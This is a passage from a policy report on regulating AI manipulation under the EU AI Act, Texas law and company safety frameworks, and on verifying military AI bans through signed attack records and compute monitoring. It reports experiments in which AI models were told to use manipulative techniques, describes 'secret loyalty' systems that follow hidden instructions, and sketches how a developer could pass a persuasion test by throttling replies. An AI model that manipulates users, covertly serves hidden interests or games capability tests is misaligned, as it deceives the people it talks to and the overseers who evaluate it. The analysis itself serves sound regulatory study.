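| Technique | A false guarantee | Dozens of claims, mostly true, all favouring one side |
| Distorted decision | He invests because he believes the guarantee | Unclear, since voters may have changed their minds for good reasons |
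| Significant harm | He could lose his savings | Hard to show, since voting differently doesn't injure the voter |

The election chatbot is closer to what most people mean by mass manipulation, but Article 5(1)(a) barely covers it. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that profiling voters for political advertising could affect them significantly without doing them significant harm. The guidelines mention broader harm to society, but mainly as something that may accompany harm to individuals. The article is therefore a good rule against fraud and dangerous companion chatbots, but it may not cover a campaign that changes a million votes.

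### Enforcement so far

A company that breaches the prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission concludes that authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are severe.

Authorities have had little time to use them. Future of Privacy Forum dates national enforcement from August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. Many countries were not ready in any case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. As of February, Future of Privacy Forum had found no enforcement action under the Act. The Commission gained its own powers over general-purpose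 models in August, including the power to demand access to a model for testing, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In its May 2026 report, the European Commission reviewed whether the list of prohibitions needed to change. Most member states thought it was too early to tell. The Commission promised to watch companion chatbots and addictive design, but thought existing law already covered the worst cases. It listed a suggested ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging among the proposals that did not appear to meet the threshold for a prohibition.

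### A rule based on intent

Texas's ban depends on intent rather than effects. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody followed the encouragement. The evidence of intent would be design documents, instructions to the model and internal messages.

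But like the law on fraud, an intent rule doesn't cover harm that nobody intended. A companion chatbot might learn during training that agreeing with a lonely teenager's dark thoughts keeps the conversation going. Article 5(1)(a) could cover that case, but the Texas rule probably doesn't. The Texas list also omits financial loss and political influence. Intent would be fairly easy to prove against someone who ordered ten thousand fake personas before an election, but the Texas rule would apply only if that person was encouraging violence, self-harm or crime.

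### Limits on persuasive ability

The alternative is a capability limit on persuasion. The *Global Call*'s expert-level threshold is only partly such a limit, because the ban also requires a manipulative use. The experts who met in London proposed a stricter version that would bar the release of any system able to shift beliefs or create romantic attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large share of its users. The Future Society reports that they suggested measuring this with uplift studies, which compare the results people get alone, the results they get with AI help, and the results AI gets by itself.

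Companies have also tried to write such thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, which are abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached it. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders can't easily tell how close a model is to the level. A model that reached it would need more safeguards but wouldn't automatically be banned.

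In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had graded persuasion from low to critical, and the company had promised not to deploy a model that remained above medium after safeguards. The revised framework covers severe harms that are measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and OpenAI said persuasion did not fit those criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

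OpenAI replaced a capability limit with a behaviour limit and a use ban. That is reasonable for a harm that builds up slowly and that people can partly reverse. It is a less convincing reason to stop measuring persuasion, because a company that no longer tests for it won't know when its other safeguards have become too weak.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it and so agreed to assess a risk it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. Each company must set a threshold for unacceptable risk, but the code lets the company decide what that threshold is.

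### What the experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI persuasive by having 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Model size and personalized messages mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

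A model that passes a persuasion test before release may become noticeably more persuasive soon afterward, because the customer writes its instructions. If its weights are public, the customer can also retrain it.

The evidence on tailoring is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the cases where there was a difference. Without those details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The mixed evidence matters because the London proposal describes superhuman persuasion as made possible by profiling. If large amounts of general information work nearly as well, a ban on profiling would leave most of the persuasive power in place.

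The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) are the closest match to the *Global Call*'s test. They involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

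AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

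Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and length of its replies. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell at the same time, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

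True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very poor at telling them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate.

Whether it is manipulation to give someone 37 claims in 14 minutes depends partly on why quantity persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that answers a person's doubts, which would make the AI a good advocate. Or people may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. That looks much more like bypassing their judgement, even if every claim is true, but the transcript would be the same in both cases.

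The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. People could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference is large, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is barely against a person's interests, so the result doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about harmful persuasion.

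Most of the change in opinion faded within five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The experiments paid strangers to read text attentively, and they didn't compare the AI with politicians, experienced salespeople or friends. They show that AI has passed expert level in text, an important medium, but they don't establish that it has done so in all media.

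### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation itself, which none of those experiments did. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence participants' views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but specified no such techniques and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

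In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8 percent did when it had only the goal. But there was no significant difference in how many people changed their views or acted on them. Both versions of the AI beat the cards on most of the policy measures, and the extra manipulation seemed to add little. Appeals to fear and guilt even went with *less* change, while casting doubt on the participant's surroundings and maligning other groups went with more. (These last results are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.)

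The results also differed by subject and country. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held. Results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its model only on British voters could learn very little about its effect on Indian patients.

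For a drafter, the most important result is that technique and effect are only weakly related. A ban on manipulative techniques might leave most of the persuasion in place, and a ban on large effects would catch plenty of honest argument. Article 5(1)(a) applies only when both are present, so it protects ordinary persuasion but leaves out much of what people fear.

### One point across ten million people

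A threshold set at expert level also needs a test that can detect small differences. Suppose people's opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a regulator wants to know whether a model is one point more persuasive than human experts. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. The last number is the difference the regulator wants to detect. Because the formula squares it, smaller differences require many more people. Detecting an advantage of five points would take about 390 people per group, while detecting half a point would take about 39,000.

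At 14 minutes each, 9,800 conversations would take the human experts almost 2,300 hours, or about 41 hours for each of the 56 debaters. The regulator could reduce this time by measuring opinions beforehand, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. If opinions before and after the conversation had a correlation of 0.8, the regulator would need about 3,500 people per group. But the test covers only one model with one set of instructions, and companies release new models every few months.

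The *Global Call* covers only systems that "demonstrably" exceed experts, which gives companies a reason to run weak tests. With 400 people per group, a study would miss a real one-point advantage more than nine times out of ten, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference. A better rule would require the company to show that any advantage is smaller than a stated margin. A small study couldn't show this, so an inconclusive result would count against the company.

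A one-point shift in average opinion can change the result of a vote when it applies to a whole population. In a hypothetical referendum, ten million voters have opinions that form a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes yes. If the average rises from 49.5 to 50.5, about 160,000 people cross the middle, and the yes vote goes from 49.2 percent to 50.8 percent, which changes the result from no to yes. No individual has changed much, and a survey of a few hundred people would probably not detect the shift.

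This is an extreme case because the AI would have to reach every voter and nobody could be using AI for the other side. If it reached only one voter in 20, about 8,000 people would cross the middle. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, reach can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

The expert threshold also ignores reach. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes would occupy roughly 1,500 canvassers full-time for a year. An AI system exactly as persuasive as a canvasser could hold them all in a few days without exceeding human expert levels. A developer could even pass the test by making the model write briefly and slowly, since that removed its lead over the debaters, and then run a million copies. A limit on the number of automated conversations would address this danger more directly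 than a limit on skill.

### Speech, advertising and proof

American courts would probably strike down a ban on systems that persuade too well. The First Amendment strongly protects political argument, and it covers many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to hold military medals. A law aimed at a particular kind of deception has a better chance. The Constitution has never protected fraud, and in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) the Court accepted that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. A law against chatbots that give voters the wrong election date would therefore probably survive.

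A ban could also catch ordinary advertising and campaigning, so the EU excludes lawful persuasion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an advertisement may appeal to the emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. A capability limit can't separate lawful persuasion from manipulation. A strict version of the London proposal would outlaw the system that raised three times as much as the canvassers for Save the Children, though hardly anyone would object to that system if the information it gave donors was accurate.

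Causation is harder to prove. Participants in London doubted that anyone could prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, because people react differently and often much later. A regulator could partly address this by testing a chatbot on randomly chosen groups, as medical trials do with drugs. Such a trial can show that a drug causes strokes without identifying which patients would have had one anyway. Article 5(1)(a) allows for this kind of evidence because harm need only be reasonably likely.

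Researchers can't ethically expose people to financial ruin to test whether a chatbot would cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and small bonuses for this reason, so any claim about significant harm has to go beyond what their experiment measured. Researchers also can't run a trial on a past election, because there is no comparable electorate that the campaign didn't reach. The Future Society reports that several of the London participants feared nobody would ever act if quantifiable evidence were required. This concern is valid for systems still on sale, where a regulator can order precautions on moderate evidence, but it would be wrong to impose the Act's highest fines on such evidence.

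Lawful messages can add up to a mass effect, and this objection to a ban on manipulation has no good answer. A party could send ten million voters accurate, one-sided and clearly labelled arguments. None would deceive anyone, and the labels would probably not weaken them, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If the party wins because its rival couldn't afford the same system, the problem is unequal power, and a ban on manipulation is the wrong remedy. Spending limits and public records of automated campaigning would work better. AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, so it could either increase or reduce that inequality.

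### Narrower bans

Most of these difficulties shrink if a rule prohibits something that an inspector can find in the system or the transcript. The London participants identified one possibility, "secret loyalty", where a company covertly designs a system to serve its own interests or a customer's instead of the user's. An assistant that claims to give neutral voting advice while following hidden instructions to favour one party would break a rule against secret loyalty even if it persuaded nobody. Inspectors could look for the instructions and compare the assistant's answers about each party. A preference built in through training would be harder to find, but inspectors would at least know what to look for.

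Lawmakers could also ban particular techniques, such as inventing a deadline or lying about how to vote. They shouldn't expect such bans to make AI much less persuasive, because some techniques may add little to a model's persuasive power. The bans would still protect people from being lied to or frightened, which is worth doing for its own sake, and honest companies would lose very little by complying.

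Children are the easiest group to protect in this way. Article 5(1)(b) already forbids AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and the European Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. But that prohibition also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, which are hard to prove. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* goes further with an item against "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors" that does not mention resulting harm.

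People would still argue over what counts as "manipulative", but "hidden" can be defined quite precisely. The Future Society lists prompts that encourage children to hide their conversations from their caregivers. A regulator can pose as a 12-year-old, talk to a chatbot for a few weeks and check whether it ever suggests keeping a secret from her parents. Some of the London participants warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to expression and association, or stop them learning to live with AI. Banning chatbots from asking children for secrecy avoids most of these problems, because a child can still use the chatbot and talk to it about anything. The ban would need one exception, for children who are in danger from their parents and need help from someone else.

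## Can states check that military bans are obeyed?

A country cannot test another's missile force by posing as one of its officers, the way a regulator can test a chatbot by posing as a child. Armed forces hide how their weapons work because an enemy could use the knowledge. A government that suspects its rival of cheating on a ban may cheat too, or refuse to sign. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Verification was a major point of contention before senators rejected a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1999, according to Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, adds that opponents of arms control have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext.

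### Telling weapons apart without giving away secrets

An arms agreement needs enough openness for others to detect cheating, but openness also reveals secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology determine how hard this trade-off is.

One factor is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how makers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The other factor is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If an army uses a technology everywhere, inspectors who examine it will learn about much more than the weapon they are checking.

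| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: states watch from a distance or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: agreement nearly always fails |

Long-range rockets show how much it can matter whether states can tell weapons from similar technology. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on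 limits.

A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to check because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. In talks on these weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about American space systems.

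Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies over 29 periods. In five combinations of technology and period, military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian uses and the technology was widely integrated. Only one of the five, biological weapons, produced an agreement. They expect military AI to face the same problem, because the evidence of a military purpose is in source code that governments won't want to show. They suggest managing what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

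Their forecast about AI is less certain than their history. Their data set excludes technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they largely describe AI as that kind of technology. They also had to judge each technology's properties when they already knew how the case had turned out. Still, the theory explains why a ban on delegating a decision to software is so much harder to check than a limit on battleships.

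### Four earlier hybrids

Some existing weapons treaties define what they ban by combining an object with its purpose, design or use. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and has killed soldiers, so a ban on every chemical that can kill would have closed much of the chemical industry. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Intention alone would be nearly impossible to check, so the treaty also requires "the types and quantities" to fit the permitted purpose. A factory owner could plausibly claim to make chlorine for swimming pools, but couldn't plausibly claim a permitted purpose for several tonnes of nerve agent.

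Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, owners declare their chemicals and plants, and inspectors compare those declarations with what they find. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility excludes a plant that makes a relevant chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided the chemical is no more than 3 percent of the total product and the plant remains subject to declaration and inspection. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

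The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system has not stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks. But the investigators could work from declarations, samples and a legal definition. Inspectors would have much less to measure with targeting software, because one copy can serve a thousand drones.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes how delegations disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation thought it covered a laser with blinding as one of its functions, the French thought it meant "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC, for which Doswald-Beck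 worked, persuaded them to write the American meaning into the text.

Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol prohibits only use and transfer. It has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. Armies may still use laser range-finders, which can blind people by accident, if they take all feasible precautions.

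The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons because its ban depends on what sets off the device. The treaty text on the UN Mine Action Service website defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition covers a charge that the victim sets off by a tripwire, where nobody has decided to kill that particular person, but not the same charge set off by a soldier watching the road.

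A soldier can make that change in the field, much as a drone operator can change a setting. Canada's implementing law deals with this by covering mines that someone has "designed, altered or intended" to explode in the forbidden way. A treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same words, so that shipping a drone in its ordinary mode would not be enough to exempt it.

The Mine Ban Treaty also shows how compliance can be checked without a permanent inspectorate. Members report their stockpiles, minefields and destruction programmes to the UN every year. If one member suspects another, it can demand an explanation within 28 days, and a majority of members can send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice. The host may shield sensitive equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. Campaigners also publish an annual survey, which Gubrud and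 Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call the treaty's verification mechanism in practice. However, buried mines injure people and can be dug up, so they leave physical evidence that a software setting does not.

The fourth precedent, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, is the worst. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The wording is close to that on chemicals, but the convention has no inspectors to apply it. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

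The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it hidden within Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

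Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was also cheating until a tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him otherwise. Inspections might therefore have both exposed the Soviet programme and weakened one of the excuses for it. When negotiators finally produced a draft inspection system in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

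### Autonomy as a setting

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check. Altmann points out that an armed drone needs a bomb bay, a gun or attachment points under its wings, and inspectors could look for these. But about 40 countries owned armed drones in 2024, and he thinks it is too late to persuade them to give the drones up. A ban on autonomous attack would have to allow remotely controlled drones, and the same aircraft can operate either way.

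An inspector could measure and photograph the two-mode loitering munition described in the section on autonomous weapons without learning whether it can choose its own targets. The inspector could learn more by reading the control software, but the owner could install a different version after the inspection. For this reason, Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

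Governments don't want anyone reading the software either. On 4 September 2026, as experts in Geneva prepared to adopt their text on autonomous weapons, Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read it as requiring "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so inspectors who read its code could learn commercial secrets as well as military ones. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem with widely integrated technology.

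Some preparations would still be visible. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. That is still plausible for swarms that attack ships or air bases, but less so for a small drone, which engineers can test partly in simulation and partly in any large field.

### A record of who gave the order

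Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check each attack afterwards. Their treaty would require a human to select every target and decide on every attack, and armed forces would keep evidence that someone had done so. The method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. As the two researchers first described it, and as Altmann updated it in 2024, the procedure works like this:

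1. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves to the control station, perhaps with physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The station records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to attack.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to examination, stores a hash of that recording and the time of the order.
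4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes from both boxes. The state keeps the recordings.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack and calculates its hash again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the recording.

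The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or those that look suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious signs are a reaction too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

Random checks could work well against frequent cheating. Suppose an armed force has recorded 10,000 attacks, and 50 of the recordings show that no human chose the target. If inspectors examine 200 recordings, they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. With 600 recordings, the chance rises to about 95 percent. Checking a small share of the recordings would therefore be enough to make routine violations risky.

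The procedure also largely answers Türkiye's objection. The owner keeps the weapon's source code and training data, and the only software outsiders can examine is in the glass boxes. Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the additional cost to be negligible.

### Gaps in the record

A matching hash proves that a recording hasn't changed since the glass box registered it, but the recording could have been misleading from the start. For example, an armed force could let software choose the target and have a soldier press the button for the camera. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person.

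Drones without a glass box are a more serious problem. They add nothing to the list that inspectors sample from, so the calculation above doesn't apply to them. Investigators would have to start from the damage and look for a matching record. If they found none, they would still have to show whose drone it was, and both sides may be flying the same model.

Loitering munitions also destroy themselves when they attack, along with any data stored on board. Altmann would have them send their data to the control station just before impact. But enemy jamming would interrupt that transmission, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want drones that can finish an attack alone. A missing record could mean a violation, a jammed signal or a broken transmitter. A treaty could forbid attacks without a working link, but commanders would then be unable to use the weapon when they most wanted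 it.

Even without the recordings, a thief who stole the database could learn how often a unit attacks and when it is busiest, because the codes come with exact time stamps. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore a little optimistic when they say the thief would find only strings of gibberish. Inspectors could reduce the risk by collecting the codes less often, though a state would then have more time to tamper with the boxes.

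The records would be most useful for showing how much attention a person paid before approving an attack, a question the Geneva text largely leaves open. A recording would show what was on the screen and whether the operator looked at it for two minutes or two seconds. Under Gubrud and Altmann's strict standard, a commander must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must hold fire if that isn't possible. Most AI-generated target lists would fail this test. If armed forces also had to preserve the AI's recommendations, investigators could establish whether it had proposed a target such as the school in Minab.

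All this remains a concept. Eleven years after the first proposal, Altmann was still calling for research into ways of cheating, rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and a decision on how to include automatic close-in guns. He considers lack of political will the main obstacle, and doesn't know whether states would hand over the recordings when asked. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would supplement the records with routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, make and keep such weapons. They also expect national intelligence services to notice any violation large enough to threaten another country's security, so a secret fleet would probably be detected, though a few illegal attacks might not be.

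### Nuclear command

Checking recordings after a nuclear launch is useless, since the people who would request them may be dead. Inspecting the launch system beforehand is also unrealistic, because an inspector who learned how warnings reach a president and how orders reach the missiles would know where to cut those connections. Some of the same satellites and radio links serve conventional forces, so an inspection could reveal a lot about those forces too.

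New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House notes. Its provisions for inspecting missiles and bombers ended too. Now that the two countries no longer allow those inspections, they are unlikely to let each other examine their command software.

States could still declare, for each step from the first warning to the launch order, whether AI plays a part and what a person must do. These declarations would need careful wording, because states mean different things by "nuclear command and control". Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems, whereas the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. A Chinese declaration about "command systems" might therefore leave out equipment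 that an American reader assumed it covered.

Nobody could confirm such a declaration directly, but other evidence could contradict it. If a budget document, a defector or an engineer's careless conference talk revealed an automatic launch system, the state could not claim that it had never ruled one out. A false declaration could also make rivals complacent, so they have good reason to test any declaration rather than accept it as proof.

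Exchanges of doctrine, in which officers explain how they would handle a warning, may also help correct mistaken beliefs about a rival. Alibek's tour shows that officials can hold such beliefs for years and give them up after a visit. If one country's planners wrongly think the other has automated its retaliation, they may feel pressure to automate their own. A conversation between officers wouldn't disprove that belief, but detailed answers about who checks a warning and what happens when two sensors disagree are harder to invent than a general promise of human control.

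States might let foreign engineers examine a spare launch console to confirm that software alone cannot operate it. The United Kingdom and Norway have practised a comparable task, confirming that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled without revealing its design, and Altmann suggests similar cooperation for testing his glass boxes. But the engineers would learn only how that console works, not what the state has installed in its bunkers.

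Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Perry World House is more hopeful about such measures than about a new treaty on warheads. Some testing practices are already public because of AI's commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to them without anyone disclosing a classified programme. Militaries also adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement has some years to work before it is out of date.

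### Monitoring computing power

Some proposals for checking AI agreements avoid the software and monitor the computers. Training a leading model takes a large number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors can estimate the largest training run a data centre could have carried out from a simple product:

training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

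A data centre running 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40 percent of capacity performs about 10^25 operations, if each chip is capable of 10^15 operations per second. Reaching 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, in the same time would take 100,000 such chips, which a country would struggle to hide.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds a method for checking what the chips did. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors could later check that the log accounts for the fingerprints. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly amass chips. Like Gubrud and Altmann's records, the method relies on evidence that the owner keeps and cannot easily alter.

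Compute monitoring suits a cap on very capable AI, but inspectors can't use it to find out what a model is used for, and an armed force can change that use within a day. The systems covered by the two military proposals don't need large models either. A vision system that recognises trucks might take one of those chips about three days to train, or roughly 10^20 operations, a millionth of the US threshold. It would then run on a small processor inside the drone.

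### Whether an unchecked ban restrains anyone

In 2021, a US government commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann). If that is still true, states could reasonably ask whether a ban would change anything.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind at up to a kilometre. The Pentagon cancelled the American programme during the talks on the ban. Doswald-Beck reports that by 1996 there were signs the Chinese company had withdrawn its product too.

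A ban can have this effect without inspectors because many people have to cooperate to build a weapon. Lawyers review it, legislators pay for it, companies supply the parts and officers train soldiers to use it. Each can object more easily to a weapon the country has promised not to have. The promise also affects honest governments, which would otherwise build the weapon simply because nothing prevented them.

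Sceptics can reply that these were easy cases. Armies had other ways of disabling an enemy, and the protocol let them keep the lasers they valued most. Autonomous weapons offer a much larger advantage. Altmann himself notes that they could react in a fraction of a second, while a remotely controlled drone waits for a signal and a human decision. The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best example, since the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States had given up such weapons. An unverified ban may restrain democracies with a free press more than it restrains secretive governments.

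The Soviet case also shows that violations of an unverifiable ban can still become known. Suppose a government would gain *g* from cheating, would lose *c* if exposed, and thinks the chance of exposure is *q*. Cheating is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *q* × *c*. If the loss from exposure would be ten times the gain from cheating, a 10 percent chance of exposure is enough to make cheating unattractive. Inspections raise *q*, but even without them, leaks and defectors keep it above zero. The Soviet leaders presumably thought *q* was very small, and they were nearly right for about 15 years.

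This calculation leaves out what happens to a country that keeps its promise, which matters more in deciding whether to sign. When the Soviet Union cheated, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Similarly, if a rival secretly broke a ban on AI nuclear launch, a country that kept humans in charge of its own launch decisions could still retaliate. The rival's automation would increase the risk of an accidental attack, but the country would face that risk whether or not it had signed. It would therefore lose very little by accepting a ban it couldn't verify, and might gain a great deal if the ban gave cautious officers on the other side more influence.

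A broad ban on autonomous weapons requires more trust, because a country that obeyed it could lose a battle to one that didn't. Gubrud and Altmann consider the records, inspections and investigations they propose sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people and nonstrategic military targets, but think that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people therefore suits a treaty with weak verification better than a ban on autonomous attacks against ships or air defences does.

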